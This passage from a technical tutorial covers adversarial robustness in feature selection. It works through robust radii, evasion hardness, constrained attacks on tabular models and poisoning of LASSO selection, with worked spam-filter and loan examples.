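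Gradient descent cannot minimise a count of errors, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. TRADES, the training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues built on the split, therefore replaces both terms with smooth upper bounds. The term for boundary error penalises a model for scoring an altered input differently from the original. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) repeats the criticism that this term pulls the two scores together even when the model misclassifies the original. By the definition above, such an input has no boundary error to reduce. A later method, MART, treats correctly and incorrectly classified inputs separately.

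A feature search compares trained models, so it can count errors directly instead of using the smooth version of the loss, provided that it can determine which inputs have a radius below ε.

### An exact formula for linear models

For a linear model this is easy. The model computes f(x) = w · x + b and answers "spam" if the result is above zero. As in the FGSM example, an attacker who can change each feature by up to r can move the score by at most r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The answer flips when r‖w‖₁ reaches |f(x)|, so

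l-infinity radius = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

The toy filter with weights 6, 3 and −8 gave the spam email a score of 0.50. The email's radius is 0.50/17, or about 0.029, so an attack with ε = 0.05 succeeded.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove the formula for every norm. For Euclidean distance (l2), the denominator is ‖w‖₂, the square root of the sum of squared weights. For total change (l1), it is the largest absolute weight. The same email is 0.048 from the boundary in l2 and 0.0625 in l1. These formulas ignore limits on the features. For example, a word frequency cannot be negative.

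By the same formula, deleting a feature can raise or lower the radius. If the toy filter loses "george" and keeps its other weights, the score of this email stays at 0.50 while ‖w‖₁ drops from 17 to 9. The radius rises to 0.056, and the attack with ε = 0.05 now fails. If the filter loses "order" instead, the score drops to 0.20 and ‖w‖₁ to 14, so the radius shrinks to 0.014. In general, deleting a feature increases an email's radius if the feature's contribution to the score, divided by its absolute weight, is below the current radius. That ratio is 0 for "george" and 0.10 for "order".

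George's colleagues also write "remove" now and then, and the filter no longer has a way to recognise their mail, so natural error may go up while boundary error goes down. Retraining the model on the remaining features would change the weights again.

### Why exact answers are hard for neural networks

In a common type of neural network, each hidden unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network is linear and the formula above applies. But an attacker's change to the input can switch units on and off, and each pattern of active units has its own linear formula. A hundred hidden units allow up to 2^100 patterns, about 1.3 × 10^30. To prove that an input is safe, a program has to rule out a harmful change in every pattern the attacker can reach.

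Some methods can skip many patterns, but no known method avoids the combinatorial explosion in every case. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, note that measuring robustness exactly means solving an NP-hard problem for every test input, a result they credit to Katz and colleagues. A feature search repeats this work for every model it trains. Forward selection on Spambase trains up to 1,485 filters, so checking each on 1,000 emails would take about 1.5 million such computations.

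### Accuracy under attack and hardness of evasion

We can estimate robust accuracy by attacking each candidate with PGD and counting the errors. PGD can miss input changes that cause errors, so the estimate is only an upper bound.

PGD's misses matter more in a search than in a single test. A search keeps the highest-scoring of hundreds of candidates, and a candidate can score well either because it is robust or because PGD works badly on it. The more candidates there are, the more chances the search has to keep one that PGD works badly on. Published defences have passed tests for the same reason. Ford and colleagues re-examined several for image classifiers, including JPEG compression, that had stopped attacks only by making gradients vanish.

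Accuracy under attack also depends on a fixed ε. A subset that survives ε = 0.05 may collapse at 0.06, and the score gives no warning. Hardness of evasion avoids the fixed budget by averaging the smallest change that gets each malicious input past the model:

S = average over malicious x of [ min c(x′, x), over all x′ that the model calls legitimate ],

where c is the cost of the change. If each feature records whether a word is present, S is the average number of words a spammer has to add or remove. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, use this measure in the wrapper method that came up in the dispute over small feature sets. It is close to an average robust radius, but covers only the inputs that someone has a motive to disguise.

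S is an average, though, so it doesn't show how many spam emails can get through with only a few changes. Suppose that with a filter using one set of features, half of all spam needs one changed word to get through and the other half needs 19, so S = 10. With a filter using another set, every spam email needs eight, so S = 8. Against a spammer willing to change five words, the first filter stops half the spam and the second stops all of it, even though the first has the higher score.

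Measuring hardness of evasion still requires an attack to find the smallest change that gets a spam email past the classifier. A formula gives this change for a linear model and Euclidean distance. For curved boundaries, Zhang, Chan and colleagues follow the gradient, which can lead into a flat region where the email still counts as spam and no direction looks better than any other. They therefore run the search twice, once from the spam email and once from the nearest legitimate one, and keep the result closer to the original spam email. This may still be only a local minimum, and a real spammer might find a smaller change, so the measured S can overstate security.

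### Weight evenness

For linear models there is a measure that needs no attack. The idea is that a filter that depends heavily on two words is easy to beat by changing those two, whereas a filter that spreads its weight over many words forces the spammer to change many. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure this as

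E = ‖w‖₁ / (d × largest |wᵢ|),

where d is the number of features. E is 1 if all weights have the same size and 1/d if only one is not zero. The toy filter gets 17/(3 × 8) = 0.71. An older definition, which Zhang, Chan and colleagues quote, adds up the sorted weights step by step and also gives 0.71 here.

Zhang, Chan and colleagues hoped to use evenness as an easily computed proxy for how hard a classifier is to evade. They trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each, computed both measures, and found almost no correlation. They suggest this is because evenness depends only on the weights and not on the data.

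The radius formulas make this more precise. An input's l1 distance from the boundary is |f(x)| divided by the largest weight, and its l-infinity distance is |f(x)| divided by ‖w‖₁. Dividing the first by the second cancels |f(x)| and leaves exactly d × E. For the toy filter, 0.0625/0.029 is about 2.1, which is 3 × 0.71. So evenness compares two kinds of attacker with each other. It cannot tell whether either of them has a hard job, because that depends on |f(x)|, which has dropped out. (If the 200 classifiers also had similar evenness, that would have pushed the correlation towards zero as well.)

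Controlling the weights during training works better because the training loss also takes |f(x)| into account. Demontis and colleagues build on a theorem that training a linear support vector machine against bounded worst-case changes is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The right penalty depends on the attacker's norm. Against an l1 attacker, it is the largest absolute weight, which leads to weights of similar size. Against an l-infinity attacker, it is the sum of the absolute weights, the penalty the LASSO uses to remove features. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) likewise links sparse weights in linear models to l-infinity robustness and finds that dense weights can be nearly optimal in l2.

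Demontis and colleagues tried several penalties on spam with 200 word features and on PDF malware with 114 keyword counts, against attackers who preferred to change few features. As the theorem predicts, the classifier with the penalty on its largest weight resisted these attacks best. On the PDF data, one classifier resisted attack better than the standard one despite having less even weights. Evenness was misleading here because it is calculated as if every weight were equally open to attack, but the simulated attacker could only add keywords, since deleting them may break the file.

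### Errors under random noise

Another test that takes little compute adds random noise to each input and counts how often the model's answer becomes wrong. It needs no gradients, so it also works on decision trees. Support for it comes mainly from Ford and colleagues, who argue that errors under noise and adversarial examples are two symptoms of the same problem.

For a linear model the link is exact. If the noise in each feature is normal with standard deviation σ, the noise in the score is normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. An input at Euclidean distance d from the boundary then crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), and solving for the distance gives

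d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues work through an example with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so typical noise at this σ moves the image by 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A model that fails on just 1% of noisy copies about 5.5 away must therefore fail on some image more than 20 times closer.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on five image networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. They also cite a theorem about normal distributions that applies to any model. If a model errs on a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies of an image, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

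This theorem gives only an upper bound on the distance from the noisy copies to errors. A low error rate under noise raises that bound but doesn't prove that errors are far away, whereas a high rate does prove that they are close. The bound also applies to the noisy copies, not the original image. The measured link between robustness to noise and robustness to small attacks has an exception as well. An adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small attacks without improving under noise, so a search that scored models by noise would not have favored it.

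Ford and colleagues recommend reporting performance under noise and other corruptions alongside the results of attacks. This check is sensible because it would have exposed the defences that only made gradients vanish, which showed no improvement under noise. Wang and colleagues go further in Robusta by replacing attacks with noise, using errors under Gaussian noise as a proxy for boundary error.

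The noise also has to be large. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that a model with a fairly flat boundary withstands random noise about √d times as large as the smallest harmful change, where d is now the number of dimensions. Testing with noise no larger than an attacker's budget would therefore reveal almost no harmful changes, even for inputs right next to the boundary.

### Where the noise test fails

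The exact formula for linear models gives a Euclidean distance, but an l-infinity attacker is limited by the largest change to any single feature. Suppose a search compares two feature sets, one with 100 features and one with four. Each gives a linear spam filter with weights of equal size and ‖w‖₂ = 1, and each filter puts a certain spam email at Euclidean distance 1 from its boundary. Every weight is then 1/√100 = 0.1 in the first filter and 1/√4 = 0.5 in the second, so ‖w‖₁ is 10 and 2, respectively.

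| | 100 features | 4 features |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Errors under noise, σ = 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Weight evenness | 1 | 1 |
| l1 distance (total change) | 10 | 2 |
| l-infinity radius | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Score after l-infinity attack, ε = 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.6 |

The noise test rates the two sets as equal, and so does weight evenness. But an attack with ε = 0.2 gets the email past the first filter and fails against the second. (Hardness of evasion measured by total change would favour the larger set five to one, which is correct for an l1 attacker and backwards for this one.)

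A small advantage in Euclidean distance is enough to break the tie in favour of the wrong filter. If the 100-feature filter puts the email at distance 1.5, noise flips its label only 0.13% of the time, so that filter now does better on the noise test. But its l-infinity radius grows only to 0.15, and the attack still works. To match the four-feature filter's radius, it would need a Euclidean distance of 5.

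The same thing happens with the imaginary filter. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the strong feature alone gets 9.0% of emails wrong and the hundred weak features get 0.4% wrong. A search that minimised errors under noise would therefore choose the weak features, as a search for clean accuracy would, even though their robust accuracy against an l-infinity budget of 0.5 is 2.3% and the strong feature's is 84.1%.

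Franceschi and colleagues derive the general reason by comparing the amount of random noise a linear model withstands with its worst-case radius in the same norm. In l2, the ratio of the two is about √d whatever the weights are. In l-infinity, it is proportional to ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is 10 for the larger filter above, 2 for the smaller one, and 1 for a filter with a single feature. Selecting features changes this ratio, so a search cannot treat it as a constant.

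Noise is less misleading when the candidates have the same number of features and spread their weights similarly, because the ratio is then about the same for all of them. It is also a good guide if the real attacker has an l2 budget. Linear filters don't need it in either case, because a single division gives the exact radius.

### Combining clean and robust scores

A search must also trade off clean accuracy against robustness. The example below compares five invented feature sets for a spam filter, assuming robust accuracy is measured perfectly.

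| Feature set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 86% | 68% | 77% |
| D | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| E | 84% | 66% | 75% |

A weighted sum adds the two accuracies after multiplying each by a weight. With equal weights, C wins. If clean accuracy gets more than about 76% of the weight, A wins, and if it gets less than about 43%, D wins. Because robust error already includes natural error, the weights have a simple meaning. With weight v on clean accuracy and 1 − v on robust accuracy, the search minimises

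natural error + (1 − v) × boundary error.

With equal weights, an email that the filter misclassifies only under attack counts half as much as one it misclassifies even without an attack. Whether that is right depends on how often attacks occur, which an AutoML tool cannot learn from the training table.

Another approach is to set a minimum for one score and maximise the other. If the mail provider requires 90% clean accuracy, only A and B qualify, so this method selects B, which is more robust. With a weighted sum, either A or C would score higher than B whatever the weights. A minimum is easier to explain to a client than a weight, but a small change in it can greatly change the result. Raising it from 90% to 91% leaves only A and lowers robust accuracy by ten points.

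The third option is to postpone the choice by finding the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one score without losing on the other. It contains A, B, C and D, but not E, because C is better on both scores. A person can then see that going from B to C loses four points of clean accuracy and gains 18 points of robust accuracy, while going from C to D loses eight and gains six. But someone still has to pick a candidate, which is awkward for software meant to run without help.

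Zhang, Chan and colleagues mix the first two approaches. They maximise G + λS, where G is clean accuracy and S is how hard the classifier is to evade. They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and chose 0.5, the largest that reduced the share of spam detected on clean data by at most one percentage point. Since G is a fraction and S can be a number of words, they divide λ by the largest S among the current candidates. The weight of security relative to accuracy therefore changes during the search.

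Wang and colleagues report the average of the two accuracies and a "trade-off ratio" (clean accuracy divided by accuracy under attack), which they want to be close to 1. The ratio is a poor basis for choosing features. It would select D from the table, with a ratio of 1.05, and a filter that let every email through would score exactly 1.

### Stability is a different property

Some papers also use "robustness" to mean stability, an older and different idea in feature selection research. A selection method is stable if it returns much the same features when the data change slightly. Stable selection methods draw many random resamples of the training data, run a basic method such as the LASSO on each, and keep the features it selects consistently.

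In their slides on Robusta, Wang and colleagues use three features to distinguish stable feature selection from model robustness. All three features give 100% clean accuracy, but under attack A gives 50% accuracy, while B and C each give 90%. A method that always picks A is perfectly stable but leaves the model fragile, whereas one that picks B or C at random is unstable but gives a robust model.

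Resampling changes which emails are in the sample, while an attacker changes the emails themselves. If "george" is a strong sign of legitimate mail in the full table, it will be one in nearly every resample, so a stable method keeps it with high confidence. In Wang and colleagues' test on Spambase, stable selection had the highest clean accuracy of the four methods they compared and the lowest accuracy under attack.

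The slides call stability and robustness "orthogonal", while the paper says only that they "may be". The paper's more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the example proves only that neither property guarantees the other. The two could still tend to occur together on real data, for instance because features that correlate with the label only by chance are both unstable and useless under attack. Zhang, Chan and colleagues left the connection open and suggested studying it, hoping to find a measure of security that takes little computation and doesn't require simulating attacks.

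## What an attacker can change

A robust loss can be no better than its list of allowed changes. For images, using one budget ε for every pixel is an acceptable approximation, because all pixels share a scale and a slightly altered image is still an image. The columns of a table, however, differ in type, scale and how hard they are to change, and some depend on others.

A loan application has all of these complications. The applicant cannot touch the record of past defaults that a credit bureau holds. Raising the declared income means forging payslips, whereas asking for a smaller loan costs nothing. The lender works out the monthly instalment I from the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

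I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332 over 36 months and $222 over 60. An attack that lengthens the term to 60 months but leaves the instalment at $332 produces a loan that cannot exist. No applicant can submit it, so how the model would classify it doesn't matter.

A better threat model replaces the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with a feasible set. An altered application x′ belongs to the set if the fixed fields are unchanged, every value is possible, the relations between fields hold, and the attacker has the resources to make all the changes. Leaving out changes that a real attacker could make overstates the model's robustness, and including impossible ones understates it. Using the same ε for every column can cause both errors. With ε = 0.05 on columns scaled from 0 to 1, the simulated applicant can slightly improve the bureau record,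 which a real applicant can't do, but can change the loan amount by only 5% of its range, far less than a real applicant could.

### When one feature is fixed

Suppose a lender has two features, declared income and credit record, and half of all applicants would default. Income averages 1.3 among people who would repay and −1.3 among people who would default. Credit record averages 0.9 and −0.9 in the same two groups. As in the spam filter example, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 within each group. The lender multiplies each feature by its average among people who would repay, adds the results and rejects anyone whose total is below zero. Applicants who would default can raise each alterable feature by up to 1.

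This table gives the share of those applicants that the lender rejects.

| Features used | No attack | Both features alterable | Credit record fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90.3% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Credit record | 81.6% | 46.0% | 81.6% |
| Both | 94.3% | 57.5% | 77.6% |

The best feature set is different in each column. A search for clean accuracy keeps both features. A search with a uniform budget keeps income and drops the credit record, which is the only feature that nobody can fake. Under the correct threat model, the credit record alone is best, and a lender who chose features using the uniform budget catches 61.8% of bad applicants instead of 81.6%.

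When the lender uses only the credit record, it also turns away 18.4% of good applicants, compared with 5.7% when it uses both features. Worst-case training on both features would do better than using the record alone. With a weight of 0.3 on income and 0.9 on the record, the lender would catch 82.9% of bad applicants under attack and approve 89.7% of good ones. But worst-case training needs the right feasible set too. With the uniform budget, the attacker could more than cancel the record's average of 0.9, so training would give the record zero weight.

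### Features that malware cannot lose

Some fixed features in security data are less obvious. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it on its own without stopping the malware from working. A norm is a poor measure of which changes are open to the attacker. Removing a JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF file is a tiny change in any norm but may disable the attack, while inserting many instructions that do nothing is a large change that leaves the malware working as before.

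They tested four PDF malware detectors. Two use the file's structure, one with 6,087 yes-or-no features and the other with 961. Each feature marks whether a particular path through the file's objects is present. The other two detectors use 135 features of the content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. The main test was EvadeML, an attack that deletes, inserts and swaps objects in real malicious files, then runs the results in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) to check that they still do harm.

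Tong and colleagues hardened each detector with repeated rounds of adversarial training on altered versions of the malicious files. When the simulated attacker changed feature values directly and was penalized only for the size of the change, the training made the content-based detectors robust but left the structure-based detectors vulnerable to EvadeML. The structure-based detectors became robust once the researchers held the conserved features fixed during the simulated attacks.

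Detectors trained against EvadeML, a realistic attack, stopped it but were fragile against other attacks on real files. Detectors trained against the simplified attacker, with conserved features held fixed, did well against all of these attacks, including some that altered the conserved features. A search over feature subsets can therefore probably use a simplified attacker, which takes much less computation than editing and running files, as long as someone has identified the conserved features.

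Identifying conserved features is difficult to automate. Tong and colleagues found that standard statistical methods do not identify them, so they wrote a separate algorithm to extract them. A ranking by information gain or a LASSO penalty could easily delete a conserved feature, because these methods select features by their correlation with the label, not by whether the malware needs them. Not every conserved feature is worth keeping, though, since some, such as the presence of JavaScript in a PDF, are also common in harmless files.

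### Attacks that respect the constraints

The loan formula above comes from *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), by Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, who built some of the first general-purpose attacks for constrained tables. Their loan dataset has 19 features that the attacker cannot change and 10 relations between features. They turn each relation into a penalty that is zero when the relation holds. For the instalment, the penalty is the gap between the stated value and the formula's value.

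One of their attacks, C-PGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD tries to raise. The other, MoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm that starts with many copies of the original application, mixes and mutates them, and keeps the ones that do best on three goals: fooling the model, staying close to the original and satisfying the constraints. Starting from a real application helps because it already satisfies every constraint.

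*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) avoids writing the constraints by hand by mining the training data for combinations of values that almost never occur. It then runs TabPGD, a version of PGD that scales its steps to each column and keeps whole numbers whole and categories valid. Finally, a solver adjusts a few features until the row satisfies the mined constraints.

Both teams compared their attacks on neural networks with ordinary PGD. In the table, an attack is feasible if the altered row satisfies the constraints.

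| Data | PGD: fooled the model | PGD: fooled it feasibly | Constraint-aware attack: fooled it feasibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (Simonetto and colleagues) | 22.2% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Botnet traffic (Simonetto and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Phishing sites (Ben-Tov and colleagues) | 100% | 0.3% | 67.0% |
| Bank marketing (Ben-Tov and colleagues) | 100% | 4.9% | 28.4% |
| Personal income (Ben-Tov and colleagues) | 100% | 3.5% | 32.5% |

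Ordinary PGD is misleading whether or not we count the impossible rows it produces. The bank marketing network looks defenceless if we count them, although the better attack succeeded with feasible rows only 28.4% of the time. Without them, PGD has no successes against the loan network, which MoEvA2 beat almost every time. Repairing PGD's output didn't help on the loan data because the model classified the repaired rows correctly. C-PGD succeeded only 9.85% of the time on the loan data and never on the botnet data, where it had to satisfy 360 relations.

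The comparison in *CaFA* is a little unfair to PGD. Ben-Tov and colleagues gave PGD a budget of 100 in steps of 1, while TabPGD could move each numerical feature by at most a thirtieth of its range, so some of PGD's impossible rows probably come from its large budget. But Simonetto and colleagues gave all their attacks the same distance limit and found the same pattern.

Scaling by a feature's range only roughly reflects how hard the feature is to change. Suppose an attacker may change each feature by one-thirtieth of its range. If ages in a loan table run from 18 to 78, every applicant may change their age by two years. If a single applicant reports an income of $9 million, every applicant may add about $300,000 to theirs. Ben-Tov and colleagues also try to keep the number of changed features low, reasoning that each one takes the attacker separate effort.

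The mined constraints matter as much as the attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues checked them against a few rules known to be true, for example that a client the bank had never contacted has no result from an earlier campaign. On the bank data, 5,000 mined constraints caught 75.1% of rows altered to break such a rule, while an older method with 51,000 constraints caught 7.9%. The attack succeeded about 78% of the time with a poor set of constraints, but only about 30% with a good set. Much of the apparent vulnerability therefore came from missing constraints. The good set also rejects 11.7% of genuine rows, so some of the attacks it rules out may be possible.

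They also tried the attack on 11 real phishing pages. They edited the pages by hand to match the altered features and got up to about 55% of them past the detector. One page got through after they made its web address one character longer, with one digit fewer, and put an email function in a part of the script that never runs. The mined constraints did not help in this test, since changing as few features as possible produced workable pages just as often.

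### Extra features as a defence

Simonetto and colleagues also tried a defence relevant to feature selection. They paired important features and added a column for each pair that records whether exactly one of the two is at or above its average. These columns contain no new information and left clean performance about the same, but they reduced MoEvA2's success rate from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network and from 100% to 0% on the botnet network. Adversarial retraining had a similar effect, with success rates of 85.20% on the loan network and 0.8% on the botnet network.

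A method that selects features for clean accuracy would probably delete these columns as redundant, but it is less clear whether that would be a mistake. When a real applicant changes the income field, the lender's software recalculates the extra column, so the column doesn't prevent any change to the application. It mainly gives the attack algorithm another condition to satisfy, one with no useful gradient. Some of the improvement could therefore come from making the search harder rather than the model safer, as with the defences that only made gradients vanish. On the loan data, MoEvA2 reached 84% against the defended models, but it needed 100 generations instead of 12.

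### Newer models and tools

Tabular foundation models are large networks pretrained on synthetic tables. A user supplies labelled rows as context, and the model classifies new rows without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and seven other models. Their attack runs an improved C-PGD, then the genetic search. They measured recall, the share of positive-class rows that a model classifies correctly.

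| Model | Loans: clean | Loans: attacked | Phishing: clean | Phishing: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 20.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 67.9% | 10.3% | 97.4% | 16.3% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 95.9% | 48.3% |
| TabNet | 67.5% | 0.3% | 93.4% | 9.1% |
| STG | 66.0% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 56.9% |

STG (stochastic gates) stands out for its robustness. It is an embedded feature selection method whose gates learn during training which features to switch off. Feature selection alone may not explain the robustness, because TabNet also chooses features, separately for each row, and was among the weakest models. Djilani and colleagues did not test what makes STG different.

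Measured robustness depends on how long the attack searches. On the phishing data, increasing the genetic search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the recall of both foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Hiding the model from the attacker offers little protection. On the loan data, attacks computed on a different network, VIME, cut TabPFNv2 to 9.9% and TabICL to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did.

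A model can also raise its recall by labelling more rows positive, and one that labelled every row positive would score 100%. Adversarial training raised STG's recall under attack on the loan data to 81.5%, above the 66.0% that the ordinary version reached without an attack. An attack can't improve recall, so the hardened model must have been labelling more rows positive even before the attack. Djilani and colleagues propose a defence that puts attacked rows into a foundation model's context. It raised recall under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%, but that gain may have the same cause.

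*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, an open-source tool that runs several attacks on a model and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers tried it on a network intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a tree-based method. Recursive feature elimination had cut the table to four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The researchers had removed the top-ranked feature themselves because, much like "george" in Spambase, it would not carry over to new machines. The detector was 99.74% accurate on the test data.

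On a sample of 1,000 connections, an attack called A2PM reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3% while changing the numerical features by at most 20% and keeping the categories valid. HopSkipJump, an attack from image research, caused the model to misclassify 81.8% of the sample when it ignored the table's structure, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. After the researchers forced its output into valid categories, the model still misclassified 42.9%.

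AURORA discounts impossible rows when it computes the score.

| Attacks used | Average over attacks | Strongest attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 65 | 13 |
| Unconstrained | 83 | 73 |

The unconstrained attacks make the detector look robust because the tool discounts nearly all their successes. But an attack that produces only impossible rows gives no evidence of robustness. The average of 65 also overstates robustness, because it includes an attack that never fooled the detector. Of the four numbers, only 13 is worth using in a search over features. It may still slightly understate robustness, since Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work and some combinations of protocol and state may never occur in real traffic.

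Respecting the constraints doesn't have to make a robust search slow. A2PM took 0.17 seconds for the whole sample, while one of the image attacks took seven minutes. At those speeds, attacking every model in a forward selection of 1,485 training runs would take about four minutes with A2PM and a week with the image attack.

Several of these models used features chosen for accuracy, including the four in Silva and colleagues' detector and the 10 out of 48 in Ben-Tov and colleagues' phishing data. None of the teams retrained their models on other subsets to see which would hold up better under the same constraints. Their results do show that a uniform ε can give a badly wrong estimate of a single tabular model's robustness. A search that uses a uniform ε, as Wang and colleagues' Robusta does, repeats that error for every subset it compares, and the two-feature lender example shows that the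 error can change which subset ranks first.

### Poisoning the selection

An attacker who can add data before training can also influence which features the model uses. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, give the example of spam filters that learn from their users' labels. A spammer with an account on the same system can send himself emails and label them as he likes. He might want the filter to drop a word his spam needs, or to rely on a word he can easily leave out.

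A small calculation shows how few emails this can take. Suppose a filter records each word as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and labels spam +1 and legitimate mail −1. If the features are uncorrelated, the LASSO keeps a word only when the average of word times label exceeds the penalty λ. Let λ be 0.1. Among 950 genuine emails, a word the spammer needs averages 0.12, so the LASSO keeps it. A word he can do without averages 0.06, so the LASSO drops it. He now adds 50 emails in which the first word always points to the wrong class and the second always to the right one. The averages become

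(950 × 0.12 − 50) / 1,000 = 0.064 and (950 × 0.06 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.107.

The two words have changed places, even though only 5% of the emails are the attacker's. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, would change both weights gradually without setting either to zero.

Xiao and colleagues tested LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which combines their penalties, on PDF malware. Their attacker looks for the poisoned samples that most increase the trained model's loss on clean data. When less than 5% of the training samples were poisoned, the LASSO's choice of features was almost random. When 20% were poisoned, classification error rose from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression was affected least. They also describe a subtler attack, which steers the selection towards features that are easy to alter later, but did not test it.

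The damage an attacker can do depends on what they can see. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that, on some problems, LASSO feature selection is highly vulnerable to an attacker who can see the training data but safe, with high probability, from one who cannot. In these problems, one feature sits just below the threshold for selection, and a few poisoned examples push it over. Without the data, an attacker has to guess which feature that is. The theorem covers problems constructed for the proof, so keeping a real training set secret may not protect it. Still, the result suggests that public datasets such as Spambase are a poor basis for a spam filter that keeps learning from its users.

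Stability is more useful against poisoning than against evasion because a poisoner changes the training data. A feature that barely passes the threshold will also be selected in some resamples and not others, so a selection method that keeps only consistent features would tend to leave it out. But resampling tests random changes to the data, so it can miss the worst-case changes a poisoner would choose.

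## Searching feature subsets with simulated attacks and constraints

A wrapper search already trains a model on every candidate set of features. To make it favour robust features, the software can attack each of those models and add the result to the score. Zhang, Chan and colleagues published this idea in 2016 as wrapper-based adversarial feature selection (WAFS). The search looks for the θ that maximises

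G(θ) + λ · S(θ),

where θ is the selection vector of zeros and ones, with a fixed number of ones. (In the training formulas above, θ stood for the model's weights.) G is accuracy on clean data. S is hardness of evasion, the average smallest change that gets a malicious input past the model, and λ sets how much it counts.

### How WAFS picks a feature

WAFS can run as forward selection or in reverse, as backward elimination, which starts with all the features and removes one per round. Either way, a round has four steps:

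1. For each candidate set, split the training data into five parts, train a model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test part (five-fold cross-validation).
2. Average the five accuracies to get G, and attack the malicious test inputs to get S.
3. Divide λ by the largest S of any candidate in the round.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest total, and start the next round from there.

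Without the third step, a fixed λ would give security more weight as the set got larger, because S can grow with the number of features. After the division, the most secure candidate in a round always gets exactly λ from the security term. (One passage in the paper suggests dividing by the largest cost for any single malicious input instead. That number is at least as large, so security would count for less.)

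To find S, the software needs the fewest changes that will get past each model. These are easy to find for a linear filter whose features record whether a word is present. Suppose a spam email scores 2.0, and the filter flags anything above zero. The spammer can add "george", which lowers the score by 1.2, or "meeting", which lowers it by 0.3. Misspelling "remove", "order" or "free" lowers it by 0.9, 0.5 or 0.4. Taking the largest reductions first, he needs two changes, "george" and "remove". If the filter does not use "george" and keeps its other weights, he needs all four other changes.

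For a model with a curved boundary, WAFS runs its simulated attack step by step. While the model still classifies the altered input as malicious, the attack moves the input down the gradient of the model's score. Once the model classifies it as legitimate, the attack moves it back towards the original to make the change smaller. If features can take only certain values, such as whole numbers, the attack can't take an exact gradient step, so it tries changing the features with the steepest gradients one at a time and keeps the change that helps most.

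The table shows two rounds of forward selection with invented scores and λ = 0.5. The filter already uses some words, and S is the average number of words a spammer must change.

| Word to add | Round 1: G | S | Total | Round 2: G | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "george" | 95.0% | 4.0 | 1.350 | 96.0% | 4.9 | 1.398 |
| "650" | 94.7% | 4.2 | 1.367 | 95.5% | 5.2 | 1.419 |
| "order" | 94.5% | 4.4 | 1.385 | 95.2% | 5.6 | 1.452 |
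| "remove" | 94.0% | 5.0 | 1.440 | already in | | |

In round 1, an ordinary search would add "george", which has the highest accuracy. WAFS adds "remove", which has the highest total, 0.940 + 0.5 × 5.0/5.0 = 1.440. In round 2, the largest S is 5.6, and WAFS again skips "george" and adds "order". The resulting filter has 95.2% accuracy and takes 5.6 changes to evade. If the ordinary search adds "remove" after "george", its filter has 96.0% accuracy and takes 4.9 changes to evade.

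λ = 0.5 is a heavy weight. In round 1, each extra word the spammer must change is worth ten percentage points of accuracy, and "george" would win only if λ were below 0.05. The smallest value that Zhang and colleagues tried was 0.1.

### What a greedy search costs and what it misses

Choosing 50 features out of 500 by forward selection means scoring 500 candidate sets in the first round, 499 in the second, and so on down to 451 in the last. That makes 23,775 sets, or 118,875 training runs with five folds, before simulating any attacks. Backward elimination to the same 50 features scores 123,975 sets, and most of its models are larger. Doubling both the number of features and the number to keep roughly quadruples the work.

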